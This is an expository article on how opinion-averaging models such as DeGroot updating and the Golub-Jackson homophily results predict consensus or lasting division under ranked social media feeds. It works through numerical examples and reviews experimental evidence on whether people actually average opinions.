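# Echo chambers from feed ranking: what opinion-averaging models predict and what the evidence shows

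## Opinion averaging, homophily and feeds: the basic ideas

Social media platforms use algorithms to choose which posts each user sees and in what order, a practice called feed ranking. A long-standing worry is that feed ranking surrounds people with views like their own until a population splits into camps. Researchers can examine this worry with some precision using opinion-averaging models. In these models, each person's opinion is a number that shifts towards the opinions they encounter, and researchers calculate where everyone's opinions end up.

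The best known of these models, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, seems at first to contradict the worry that feeds divide people. If some chain of attention runs from each person to every other, everyone ends up agreeing (except in some cases where opinions cycle forever). This happens however strongly people prefer others like themselves. So if ranked feeds do divide people, they must either break these chains or act on people who don't simply average opinions.

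### The DeGroot rule

Let x_i(t) be the opinion of person i in round t, a number between 0 and 1, where 0 and 1 stand for opposite positions on some issue. In the next round each person adopts a weighted average of the opinions they now see:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t), or in matrix form x(t+1) = W x(t).

In the influence matrix W, the entry W_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each row sums to one. The weights never change, so the opinions after t rounds are W^t applied to the starting opinions.

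*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) uses a network small enough to work through by hand, with three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana gives half her attention to Ben and half to Cleo, Ben listens only to Ana, and Cleo listens only to Ben. Suppose Ana's opinion starts at 1, Ben's at 0.5 and Cleo's at 0.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Highest minus lowest |
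|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In round 1, Ana moves to the midpoint of 0.5 and 0, Ben adopts Ana's old opinion, and Cleo adopts Ben's old one. The opinions fluctuate, but the distance between the extremes shrinks, and all three end at 0.6.

This happens because of how the network is connected. In a strongly connected network, everyone can reach everyone else along a chain of attention, so somebody at the bottom of the range must be listening to somebody higher up, and somebody at the top to somebody lower down. This pulls the extremes in, though not necessarily in every round, as the table shows.

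Opinions in a strongly connected network can cycle forever instead of reaching agreement. Suppose Cleo stops listening to Ben and listens to Ana instead. After one round, Ana is at 0.25 and the other two are at 1. After the next, Ana is at 1 and the other two are at 0.25, and they keep swapping these values. This happens because every loop of attention now has an even number of steps. The original network has a loop of two steps (Ana to Ben and back) and a loop of three (Ana to Cleo to Ben to Ana), and these lengths have no common factor above 1. A strongly connected network needs this property, called aperiodicity, for opinions to settle whatever the starting point, and when they settle they agree. The network is aperiodic if even one person gives some weight to their own current opinion. Most people presumably do, so the model gives little reason to expect such cycling in real groups.

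The final value is 0.6, rather than the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.5, because it is a weighted average in which Ana and Ben each count for 2/5 and Cleo for 1/5. These influence weights, written s, solve the equation s = sW. A person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to them, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives them. The only attention Cleo receives is half of Ana's, so her influence is half of Ana's 2/5. When links run both ways and people weight all their contacts equally, influence is proportional to the number of contacts.

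People in this model can agree and still be wrong. If everyone listens only to one person, everyone ends up with that person's opinion, including any error in it. Golub and Jackson prove that when people start with independent, unbiased guesses, their consensus approaches the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero.

The rule is also naive, because people who follow it treat an opinion that comes back to them through friends as fresh evidence. Still, it has some support. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, cite a network experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri in which repeated averaging described the subjects' behaviour better than more sophisticated rules did. That experiment concerned learning an unknown fact from scattered hints, so it doesn't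 show that people also average opinions when they argue about immigration or gun control.

### Homophily: preference and opportunity

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate disproportionately with others like themselves; the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word in 1954. A number for it has to allow for group size, since a member of a large group will have many friends in that group even if friendships form at random. The usual index, which the sociologist James Coleman introduced in 1958, does this. If a group makes up a share w of the population and its members have a share q of their links inside the group, then

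h = (q − w) / (1 − w).

With two equal groups and 80 per cent of links within groups, h is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. It is 0 when people ignore group membership in forming links and 1 when all links are within groups.

A high h may arise because people prefer others like themselves or because they rarely meet anybody else. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance*, separated the two explanations using data on friendships in American high schools. They reasoned that students who care about the race of their friends will make more friends when surrounded by students of the same race, while students who don't care will make about the same number anywhere. They therefore inferred preference from the number of friendships and attributed the homophily that preference couldn't explain to whom students meet.

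Asian and Black students faced nearly the same bias in whom they met. In a school where half the students were Asian, over 90 per cent of the people Asian students met were also Asian. But the two groups' estimated preferences differed widely. Asian students valued a friendship with someone of another race 90 per cent as much as one with another Asian student, while the equivalent figure for Black students was 55 per cent. White students showed no meeting bias, and their preference figure was 75 per cent. These figures depend on a particular model of how students search for friends, and the data come from the mid-1990s.

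*Social capital II* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, finds a similar split for social class. It uses the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users to examine why poorer people have fewer well-off friends than richer people do. About half of the difference comes from exposure, meaning that poorer people's schools, workplaces and congregations have fewer well-off members. The rest comes from friending bias, meaning that poorer people are less likely than richer people to befriend the well-off members who are there.

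Chetty and colleagues warn against reading friending bias as preference, since much of it depends on the setting. In their own neighbourhoods, poorer people befriend richer ones at 17 per cent below the rate expected from the neighbourhood's make-up, but this shortfall disappears in religious groups. The same people show more friending bias everywhere else, so the difference is not due to religious groups attracting unusually open people.

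A feed is also a setting, and it can change whom people encounter without changing their tastes. The Facebook study can't be used to measure this effect because it treats online links as a record of friendships made offline. Enikolopov and Petrova (2025), in *Homophily, Social Capital, and Social Trust*, argue that the algorithms that suggest new friends are important in determining homophily and get too little attention compared with those that arrange the news feed.

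### What a recommender does to the weights

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes the typical stages of a feed recommender: moderation removes forbidden material, a candidate generator picks out a manageable set of plausible posts, a ranking model scores them, and a last step adjusts the order for secondary aims such as variety. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the pool of posts eligible for one user can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Users have time to read only some of these, and they never see the posts ranked below the point where they stop.

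The score usually reflects how likely the user is to engage with the post. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy write in *A Comparative Survey Of Algorithmic Feed Recommendation System Designs* that platforms design feeds to maximise usage rather than affinity, so whether a feed ranks by agreement needs to be tested rather than assumed.

A simple example shows how ranking enters the DeGroot rule. A reader keeps half the weight on their own opinion and divides the other half equally among the posts they read. In a population split into two sides of equal size, the reader follows 20 accounts, 12 on their own side and 8 on the other. Each account posts once a day, and the reader has time to read ten of the 20 posts.

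Without ranking, the ten posts include on average six from the reader's own side and four from the other, so the other side gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If a ranker favours the reader's own side so that nine of the ten posts come from it, the weight on the other side drops to 0.05. The follow links haven't changed and still have a homophily of 0.2, but the homophily of what the reader sees has risen to 0.8. W depends on this second figure, called the effective homophily, rather than on the homophily of the follow links.

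If the ranker fills all ten places from the reader's own side, the other side's weight becomes zero. In this model, a small weight such as 0.05 only delays agreement, but a weight of zero can remove a link that agreement depends on. One reader with a one-sided feed doesn't prevent agreement, because opinions still pass between the sides through other people. The two sides also end up agreeing if nobody on the left sees the right but people on the right still see the left. The left then settles on its own opinion, and the right gradually adopts it. Averaging produces two lasting camps only if both sides stop seeing each other.

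Ranking can also give weight to accounts that previously had none for a user. In the documentation of its published code, X (2026) describes a feed that uses a single model to rank posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from accounts they don't. The posts from accounts they don't follow may come from either side.

The example makes two simplifications. It equates what people see with what influences them, although a reader may scroll past an opposing post or dwell on it angrily. It also treats the ranker's choices as fixed. If the ranker responds to readers' changing opinions, W changes from round to round, and the consensus result for fixed weights no longer applies directly.

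### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarisation

People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably. In an echo chamber, people exchange views mainly with others who already agree with them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein did much to bring the idea into debates about the internet with *Republic.com* (2001), which warned of citizens using their new power of choice to hear only what they like. A filter bubble is a pattern in what an algorithm shows someone. The phrase comes from the activist Eli Pariser, who published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011. Pariser had noticed that Facebook was dropping his conservative friends' posts from his feed without his asking, apparently because he clicked on them less.

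Polarisation concerns what people believe. It means that opinions have moved further apart than they were. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, say that they treat it as a verb and not a noun, a property of a process and not of a state. On this usage, two groups that have disagreed about abortion by the same amount for thirty years are in persistent disagreement and are not polarising. (Dislike of the other party's supporters, or affective polarisation, is something else again, and can grow while opinions on issues stay put.)

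Echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarization can each occur without the others. A mailing list of like-minded people is an echo chamber with no algorithm. Someone with friends on all sides can be in a filter bubble if their feed shows mostly one side's posts. And in a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. So a one-sided feed isn't by itself evidence that anyone's opinion has changed.

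People who worry about feeds predict that belief clusters will form. These are sets of people whose opinions are close together and apart from those of other sets. A belief cluster is polarised if it has also moved further from the others than it was at the start. Averaging on a network that has split into two separate halves readily produces belief clusters, because people in each half come to agree with one another and ignore the other half. But averaging cannot push either half beyond the most extreme opinion someone in it held at the start.

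### Measuring division

Whether a population counts as divided depends a good deal on how division is measured. Consider 100 people, 50 from each of two parties, with opinions arranged in four different ways.

| Opinions | Range | Variance | Gap between party means | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party at 0.2, the other at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.6 | two |
| Half of each party at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | two |
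| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1, parties alternating | 1 | 0.085 | 0.01 | none |
| 98 people at 0.5, one from each party at 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | one |

The range is highest for the last population, which is nearly unanimous, because two people with extreme opinions are enough to widen it. Variance handles that case well but barely distinguishes two hostile camps from an even spread of opinion. The gap between group means detects the camps in the first population but misses those in the second, where the camps cut across the parties. Two-peakedness, the presence of two separate peaks in the distribution, detects the camps in both populations. However, it doesn't measure how far apart they are, and with real data the peaks can depend on how the curve is smoothed. A measure of belief clusters should include at least the peaks and the distance between them.

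Dandekar and colleagues work with two further measures. The network disagreement index adds up squared differences of opinion over linked pairs only, each multiplied by the weight w_ij of the link:

NDI = Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)², over linked pairs.

The thought behind it is that disagreement hurts when it is with someone you know. The global disagreement index adds up the same squared differences over all pairs, linked or not:

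GDI = Σ (x_i − x_j)², over all pairs.

The global index equals the variance times the square of the number of people. The network index also depends on who is linked to whom, and Dandekar and colleagues themselves describe an awkward case for it, a network of two tightly knit, opposed factions with few links between them. For example, suppose everyone in the first population in the table is linked to everyone in their own party, and five links are added between the parties, all of weight 1. Only the five cross-party links contribute, so the network index is 5 × 0.36, or 1.8. If the same total number of links were placed at random, it would be about 446. The opinions are the same in both cases, so the global index is 900 in both.

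The two indices can move in opposite directions. For example, a stubborn person at 1 might have four acquaintances at 0, two of them just as stubborn and two who simply copy the first person. After one round of averaging, three people are at or near 1 and two are at or near 0. Disagreement along the links has fallen from 4 to about 2, while disagreement across all pairs has risen from 4 to about 6. Given long enough, all five agree and both indices fall to zero. The main theorem of Dandekar and colleagues on averaging, that it never raises disagreement on a connected network whose links run both ways, concerns the network index, so the overall spread can still rise temporarily.

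The network index can be misleading for feeds. A ranker that hides every opposing post removes the pairs that contribute to the index, so an index computed from what people see would fall when the two sides lost contact. It is safer to compute the index from the follow links, whether or not the feed is ranked, and to report the global index or the variance beside it.

### The comparison with an unranked feed

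A feed's ranking creates clusters among its users only if the same people, with the same starting opinions and follow links, would form those clusters with the ranker but not without it. Finding clusters among the users of a ranked feed doesn't show this, because the clusters may have been there already, or people may have built them by choosing whom to follow. The relevant comparison is therefore counterfactual, between a run of the process with the ranker and an otherwise identical run without it.

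The natural unranked feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* describes this as the simplest approach and the one used in the first generation of social media feeds. It gives the most weight to whoever posts most often, so it isn't neutral, but it doesn't try to predict what the reader will like.

If the follow links already form two halves with no links between them, averaging produces two clusters in both runs, so a ranker that reorders posts within each half does not cause them. In the earlier example with 20 accounts, the unranked run ends in agreement, so if a ranker fills every feed with posts from the account's own side, it causes the resulting clusters. If the ranker lets through one opposing post in ten, both runs end in agreement but the ranked run takes longer, so a snapshot taken halfway could show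 clusters that will later dissolve. The comparison therefore has to specify a date or use the final opinions. If people hold on to their initial views, both runs may end divided, and the ranker's effect is then measured by how much wider the division is with it than without it.

The ranked run can also end in agreement where the unranked run would not. This can happen if the follow links split people into two groups and the ranker adds posts from accounts they don't follow, since some of those posts may come from the other group. But platforms also suggest accounts to follow. Where those suggestions have shaped the links, a fair unranked run would have to start from the links people would have formed without them.

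## Homophily without a recommender: slower agreement, not lasting division

A population without a recommender is the baseline for judging any feed. Under DeGroot averaging, such a population eventually agrees if its network is connected, but agreement may take longer than a human lifetime. Golub and Jackson open their paper on homophily with US polls that show how slowly opinions can converge. In October 2004, 47 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats believed that Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later the figures were 41 and 7 per cent, so the gap had narrowed by only four percentage points. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006, so ranked social media feeds are unlikely to explain the slow change. Golub and Jackson ask whether homophily alone could explain it, and how much homophily delays agreement.

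### The islands model

In the model, each person belongs to one of m groups, or types, defined by traits such as age, race and profession. A table P gives the probability that two people are linked, based on their groups, and each link forms independently. The result is a multi-type random network with links that run both ways. In each round, everyone adopts the simple average of their contacts' opinions.

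In the simplest case, the islands model, all groups have the same size. Two people link with probability ps if they belong to the same group and with a lower probability pd if they don't. The average linking probability is p = (ps + (m − 1)pd)/m, and homophily is

h = (ps − pd) / (mp).

This is Coleman's index written in terms of link probabilities. For two equal groups with nine times as many links inside as across, h is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. With ten equal groups, if two people in the same group are still nine times as likely to be linked as two people in different groups, h is only 0.44, because the nine other groups together supply half of each person's links.

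Real groups differ in size and in whom they favour, so Golub and Jackson also define a general measure, spectral homophily. It is the second-largest eigenvalue of a table F, which lists the share of each group's links that goes to each group. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table scales a pattern that it otherwise leaves unchanged. For the two groups above, the rows of F are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If everybody holds the same opinion, averaging changes nothing, which gives the largest eigenvalue, 1. If one group's opinion is one unit above the midpoint and the other's is one unit below, averaging moves them to 0.8 above and 0.8 below. The second eigenvalue is therefore 0.8, the same as h, and Golub and Jackson prove that the two are equal in every islands network.

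The general measure, spectral homophily, is most useful when several traits divide people at once. Suppose a population is split into four equal groups by age (young or old) and politics (left or right). Each person has half their links in their own group, 40 per cent with the other age group on their own political side, and 5 per cent with each group on the other side. Coleman's index for a single group is 0.33. Spectral homophily is 0.8, because it reflects the strongest division in the network, which here is the political one, with 90 per cent of links staying on the same side. Agreement takes longest across that division.

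### How long agreement takes

In a large network of this kind, people within a group converge almost at once, since each of them averages over many contacts drawn from the same mix of groups. After about one round, nearly all the remaining disagreement is between groups. With two groups, the gap between their average opinions after t rounds is

gap(t) = h^t × gap(0).

If the left starts at 0.2, the right starts at 0.8, and h is 0.8, the left moves to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 and the right to 0.74. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48, and it continues to shrink by a fifth in every round.

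| Share of links inside own group | h | Rounds to halve the gap | Rounds to cut it to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 99.5% | 0.99 | 69 | 458 |

The delay in reaching agreement grows steeply as h nears 1. Once links between groups are rare, halving their number roughly doubles the delay. But the delay is finite as long as any such links remain.

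These figures assume that people give no special weight to their own current opinion. If they instead keep half the weight on it, like the reader in the earlier example with 20 accounts, they take in half as much from others. With h at 0.8, the gap then shrinks by a tenth each round and takes between six and seven rounds to halve.

The initial gap matters as much as h. Homophily by age doesn't preserve disagreement about a war if young and old start with the same average opinion of it. Golub and Jackson point out that repeated surveys could separate the two influences. If the model holds, the logarithm of the gap falls along a straight line whose slope is log h and whose starting height gives the initial disagreement. In the Iraq polls, the gap went from 38 to 34 percentage points. If people updated once a month, h would be about 0.993; if they updated weekly, about 0.998. The model doesn't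 specify how long a round of updating lasts, and two polls can't show it. They also can't distinguish extreme homophily from people who had simply stopped listening.

The main theorem covers any number of groups. It concerns the consensus time, which is the number of rounds until opinions come within a small distance of their final value, from the least favourable starting point. For a population of n people,

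consensus time ≈ log n / log(1/h),

where h is the spectral homophily and the estimate is correct to within a factor of two. For 1,000 people and an h of 0.8, the formula gives 31 rounds, so the true figure should lie between about 15 and 62. For a million people, it gives 62. Population size enters only because Golub and Jackson demand more precision from larger societies. One person's influence on the final opinion is about 1/n, and they set the permitted distance in proportion to 1/n so that even this influence has time to spread. The gap between two groups closes at the same pace in a town as in a country.

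The number of links per person does not appear in the formula. If everyone doubles their number of contacts but keeps the same mix, each group still gets the same share of everyone's attention, so the table F does not change. The number of contacts does affect how fast news spreads when people pass it on after hearing it once. That speed depends on the length of the chains between people, which is about log n / log d in a population of n people with d contacts each, and homophily hardly affects it. In a population of a million, going from 200 contacts each to 400 shortens the average chain from about 2.6 steps to 2.3 and leaves the consensus time unchanged. A platform that gives everyone more contacts in the same mix may therefore spread news faster without bringing opinions together any sooner.

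The theorem is a statement about ever larger networks, and it needs four conditions:

- The expected number of contacts, even in the least connected group, grows faster than the square of log n.
- No group dwindles to a negligible share of the population.
- The non-zero link probabilities stay within a fixed ratio of one another.
- Spectral homophily stays clear of both 0 and 1.

The condition on homophily matters most for feeds. If h approaches 1 as the network grows, the network may split into disconnected groups, which would not reach a consensus with each other. Golub and Jackson leave that case to future work.

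Real friendships are less regular than random links between types, so Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?*, simulated the averaging process on the friendship networks of 82 American high schools with 48,065 students. They defined types by grade, sex and race. Spectral homophily accounted for about half of the variation in consensus times between schools (an R² of 0.525), a large share for only three traits. The fitted line had a slope of 0.43, where the theory implies 1. Golub and Jackson suggest that traits missing from the data, or a wrong grouping of students, could produce such a mismatch. They also dropped two schools because agreement there took several thousand rounds, too many to compute precisely. The results support the model of the network, but they don't test whether students actually average their friends' opinions, since the computer did the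 averaging.

### A majority that is wrong for a time

Slow agreement can do harm before it is complete. Golub and Jackson give the example of a vote on a factual question, such as whether a country faces a threat. Everyone wants to vote for the truth, and each person starts with one piece of evidence, which may be right or wrong. People then average their opinions for some rounds and vote for the answer they think is more likely.

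Suppose a majority group makes up 60 per cent of the population, and 40 per cent of its members start with correct evidence, compared with 90 per cent of the minority group. Overall, 60 per cent of people hold correct evidence, so a vote before any discussion gives the right answer.

With h at 0.8, members of the majority group have 92 per cent of their links inside it. After one round of talking, their opinion, on a scale where 1 is the truth, is 0.92 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.44. This is below one half, so all of them now vote for the wrong answer. The minority's opinion is 0.84, so its members vote correctly, but they are outnumbered. The majority's opinion after t rounds is 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8^t, which first exceeds one half in round 4. With h at 0.99, the vote is wrong in every round from the first to the 68th.

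Discussion does this damage because opinions converge faster within groups than between them. Before anyone talks, the 40 per cent of the majority who hold correct evidence vote accordingly. After one round of discussion, they have adopted the mistaken view of the rest of their group, while the correction from outside has barely begun. Everyone ends up right in the long run, but an election may take place before then.

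### Can averaging make disagreement worse?

Dandekar and colleagues study whether disagreement can grow on the way to consensus. Their Theorem 2 shows that it cannot if disagreement is measured by the network disagreement index, the weighted sum of squared differences in opinion over linked pairs. The theorem assumes a connected network in which two linked people give each other's opinions the same weight w_ij. Each person then scales their weights, including any on their own opinion, to sum to 1 and takes the weighted average. A round of this averaging never raises the index, whatever the starting opinions and however strong the homophily. If everyone in each of the two groups above starts with their group's opinion, each round multiplies the index by 0.64, because the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.8 of its size and the index squares it.

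The result is easy to see when only one person updates. The weighted average of their contacts' opinions is the point where the weighted sum of squared differences from those opinions is smallest, so a step towards it reduces the sum. When everyone updates at once, they can overshoot. For example, two people who each adopt the other's opinion swap places, and the index stays the same. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the index never rises, even if some people are zealots, who put so much weight on their own opinion that they never move.

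When links run only one way, disagreement between linked people can rise temporarily. Suppose a commentator and 100 followers all hold opinion 0, and the commentator listens only to a source who holds opinion 1. After one round, the commentator is at 1, but the followers are still at 0 because they read the commentator's old opinion. The number of links between people who disagree has risen from 1 to 100. The followers catch up in the next round. Guaranteeing that disagreement never rises in any round requires links that run both ways with equal weight, and follow links on many platforms don't.

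A more serious limit is that the index ignores pairs without a link, so it can fall to zero while two disconnected camps remain. A process can therefore be "never polarising", as Dandekar and colleagues define it, and still leave people permanently divided. They also have a result for the global index, which counts all pairs. The global index cannot rise if, at each step, some set of people all move the same fraction of the way towards that set's average. Ordinary DeGroot weights don't guarantee that people move this way.

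They conclude more broadly that homophily can push opinions further apart only when combined with something else, such as biased assimilation. This holds if the weights people give each other's opinions are fixed, but those weights may change as opinions change.

### When influence follows similarity

Polanski and Vega-Redondo (2022), in *Homophily and Influence*, change DeGroot's model in this way. Each person observes a fixed set of people but can change how much weight to give each of them. For K rounds, people average their opinions on several issues with those of the people they observe. Each person then resets the weights in proportion to how similar their opinions have become. Similarity is measured much like a correlation, so two people count as similar if their opinions depart from some benchmark in the same direction across issues. Negative scores count as zero. Everyone then returns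 to their initial opinions and averages for another K rounds with the new weights. An equilibrium is a set of weights that this cycle leaves unchanged.

A small example set on Twitter has three people. Person 1 follows person 2, person 2 follows both of the others, and person 3 follows person 1. Each person can influence every other, directly or indirectly, so fixed weights would lead to consensus. Suppose instead that they tweet once a week and reset their weights each weekend. Person 3 starts by giving person 1 a weight of one third, which falls to 0.29 after a week and keeps falling towards zero. In the end, persons 1 and 2 each divide their attention equally between themselves and the other, and person 3 listens only to themselves, even though nobody has unfollowed anyone.

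Person 3's link to person 1 lacks support. A link between two people has support if they would still observe someone in common after that link was removed. People observe themselves, so a mutual follow always has support. A one-way follow has support only if both people follow some third person, and persons 3 and 1 do not. Polanski and Vega-Redondo prove that when K is 1 and initial opinions are uncorrelated between people, only links with support can carry influence in equilibrium.

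A link without support creates some similarity, because the reader's opinion now contains a little of the other person's, but never enough to sustain the link. Suppose a reader gives a weight of 0.7 to their own opinion and 0.3 to another person, who listens to nobody else. After one round, the similarity between the two is about 0.39, while the reader's similarity with themselves is 1. Dividing the weights in that proportion gives the other person 0.28. After a hundred repetitions, that weight is about 0.09, so the link fades, but slowly. A shared contact stops the decline by feeding both people the same opinions.

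Two groups can therefore stay apart even with many links between them. Consider 100 people in two groups of 50, where everyone observes everyone in their own group and the groups start with no influence on each other. When K is 1, the split is stable against small disturbances if every two people joined by a cross-group link observe a combined total of at most 50 members of the group opposite their own, and at least one such pair observes fewer than 50. If everyone observes 24 people on the other side, there are 2,400 cross-group links and the split still holds. But it breaks down with only 100 one-way links if they all connect one person, in both directions, to the 50 members of the other group, so the arrangement of links matters more than their number. Polanski and Vega-Redondo also show that if people have a limited number of contacts and form cross-group links at random, the chance that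 any given cross-group link carries influence approaches zero as the population grows, because two strangers from different groups rarely know anyone in common.

Here division lasts without a recommender, which shows how much the consensus result depends on fixed weights. The division also depends on the assumption that people return to their initial opinions after each short spell of discussion. With two rounds in each spell instead of one, the same 2,400 links are enough to disrupt the split. Integration also becomes easier when people carry more of their revised opinions into the next spell. The model therefore best fits people whose underlying values keep pulling them back to their initial opinions. Polanski and Vega-Redondo note that its similarity scores closely resemble those recommender systems use to find people with matching tastes.

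### Do people average?

All of this theory assumes some form of averaging. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri tested that assumption in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020) with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. They put people in networks of seven and showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed. An experimenter picked a bag at random, and each person privately received a clue that had a 5/7 chance of identifying it correctly. People then guessed which bag it was in each of about six rounds, on average, seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses each time. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned money.

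People could pass on only a guess, not how confident they were in it, so the DeGroot rule here means following the majority of the guesses one sees. A Bayesian would instead work out how much independent evidence lies behind those guesses. The two approaches differ most in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Once the members of a clan who follow the majority rule all agree, each sees a majority for the shared guess and never abandons it, even if it is wrong.

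Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked at clans that had agreed on a wrong guess in cases where Bayesian members would have changed their minds. In India, 94.6 per cent of these clans kept the wrong guess, compared with 30.3 per cent in Mexico. Fitting a mixture of Bayesian and averaging learners to the data, they estimated that 10 per cent of the Indian villagers and 50 per cent of the Mexican students were Bayesian. These estimates are imprecise (the standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points), and the Mexican students all came from one university. Still, the earlier finding that averaging beats more sophisticated rules seems to depend on who is learning.

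The experiment also shows that consensus depends on people conveying how sure they are, which they can do in an argued post but not with a bare "like". In the two-group example with 90 per cent of links inside, suppose one group unanimously answers yes and the other no. If people pass on exact degrees of belief, the gap between the groups halves in about three rounds. If people in the same network pass on only yes or no and follow the majority, everyone sees nine votes in ten for their own answer, so nobody ever changes it.

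Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, ran a similar guessing game in the laboratory and varied how much people knew about the network. This knowledge changed the share of correct guesses, whereas the DeGroot rule predicts no difference. People gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. The DeGroot rule fitted more individual decisions than the Bayesian one did, but each correctly predicted only about 25 to 30 per cent of the beliefs on which groups settled. The formulas for clusters and consensus concern those final beliefs, which a rule can predict poorly even if it describes single decisions tolerably.

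People have no political stake in the colour of a bag, so a test closer to the worry about feeds would ask Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, then let them revise their answers after seeing only those of their own party. If everyone averaged with equal influence, each party's mean would stay the same. But if people with better answers revised them less, they would have more influence on the rest. Each party's mean would then move towards the truth, and the two means could draw closer even though no information had passed between the parties. A like-minded circle therefore need not drive people to extremes, at least on questions with a checkable numerical answer. Questions of value have no such answer for the two parties to converge on.

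### Types that do not depend on beliefs

In their theorem on consensus times, Golub and Jackson allow a person's type to include almost anything that affects whom they meet, from age and schooling to whether they smoke. They exclude only the behaviours and beliefs that the model is meant to explain. In a footnote, they mention including these as a possible extension. The exclusion keeps h constant. A left-wing student who drifts towards the centre has the same age, school and friends, and so still hears from right-wing people as often as before.

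Agreement ranking breaks this condition because it orders posts by how close their stance is to the reader's current opinion, which makes that opinion the type. When the reader's opinion moves, the mix of posts at the top of the feed changes too. The gap between left and right then shrinks each round by a factor that depends on the size of the gap, rather than by a constant factor. If the ranker shows only posts from nearby opinions, two groups that start far enough apart may never see each other's posts.

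## Ranking by predicted agreement

Agreement ranking changes the influence matrix whenever opinions change, so DeGroot's result, which assumes fixed weights, isn't enough to predict the outcome. The outcome depends mainly on whether the ranker makes opposing posts rare or removes them altogether.

### Homophily that depends on distance

Let a_ij be 1 if person i follows person j and 0 if not. Under agreement ranking, the weight that i gives to j in round t is

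w_ij(t) = a_ij k(|x_i(t) − x_j(t)|) / Σ_l a_il k(|x_i(t) − x_l(t)|).

The function k describes the ranker. It gives the relative attention a post receives at each distance between its author's opinion and the reader's, and it falls as that distance grows. Dividing by the sum makes each person's weights add up to one. If k is constant, the feed is unranked and the rule is ordinary DeGroot updating.

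The effect is easiest to calculate for two equal groups in the islands model. Suppose that everyone within a group holds the same opinion and that the two opinions are a distance d apart. A reader follows people in their own group with probability ps, and the ranker gives those posts attention k(0). The reader follows people in the other group with probability pd, and those posts get attention k(d). The other group's share of the reader's attention is therefore

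c(d) = pd k(d) / (ps k(0) + pd k(d)).

In each round, both groups move a fraction c(d) of the way towards each other, which multiplies the gap by 1 − 2c(d). This factor is the effective homophily:

h(d) = (ps k(0) − pd k(d)) / (ps k(0) + pd k(d)).

This is the ordinary homophily of the follow links if k is constant. If k falls with distance, it is higher, and it rises as the two groups' opinions move further apart. The same two groups can therefore have mixed feeds on an issue where they nearly agree and one-sided feeds on an issue where they are far apart, without any change in whom they follow.

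### Three feeds on one network

The three feeds below use the earlier network, where 90 per cent of links are inside groups, so h is 0.8 without ranking. One group starts at 0 and the other at 1. The feeds' settings are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any platform.

With no ranking, the gap halves in about three rounds, as before.

A soft ranker uses k(d) = exp(−5d), which reduces the attention a post gets by about 40 per cent for every extra 0.1 of distance. At the start, about one in 1,300 of the posts people see comes from the other group, and h(1) is 0.9985. Applying the formula each round gives the following path.

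| Round | Gap | Share of attention going to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.07% |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.23% |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 175 | 0.19 | 4.1% |
| 194 | 0.01 | 9.6% |

The gap between the groups takes about 150 rounds to halve, but only about 44 more to fall to 1 per cent of its original size. As the groups come closer, the ranker shows more opposing posts, which brings them closer still. The early change is so slow that surveys at rounds 50 and 100 would make the division look permanent.

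The delay depends strongly on the size of the gap and the steepness of the ranker. Without ranking, a gap takes the same time to halve whatever its size. With the soft ranker, a gap of 1 takes 150 rounds to halve and a gap of 0.6 takes 31. If the ranker is twice as steep, with k(d) = exp(−10d), a gap of 1 takes about 11,000 rounds to halve, or 30 years at one round a day.

The third feed shows a fixed number of posts, the ten closest to the reader's opinion. Each reader follows 20 accounts, 18 in their own group and two in the other, and each account posts once a round. All 18 posts from the reader's own group are closer than the other two, so nobody sees a post from the other group. Effective homophily is 1 and the gap never changes. This would be true even if the groups started only 0.01 apart, because the ranking depends only on which posts are closer, not on how much closer they are.

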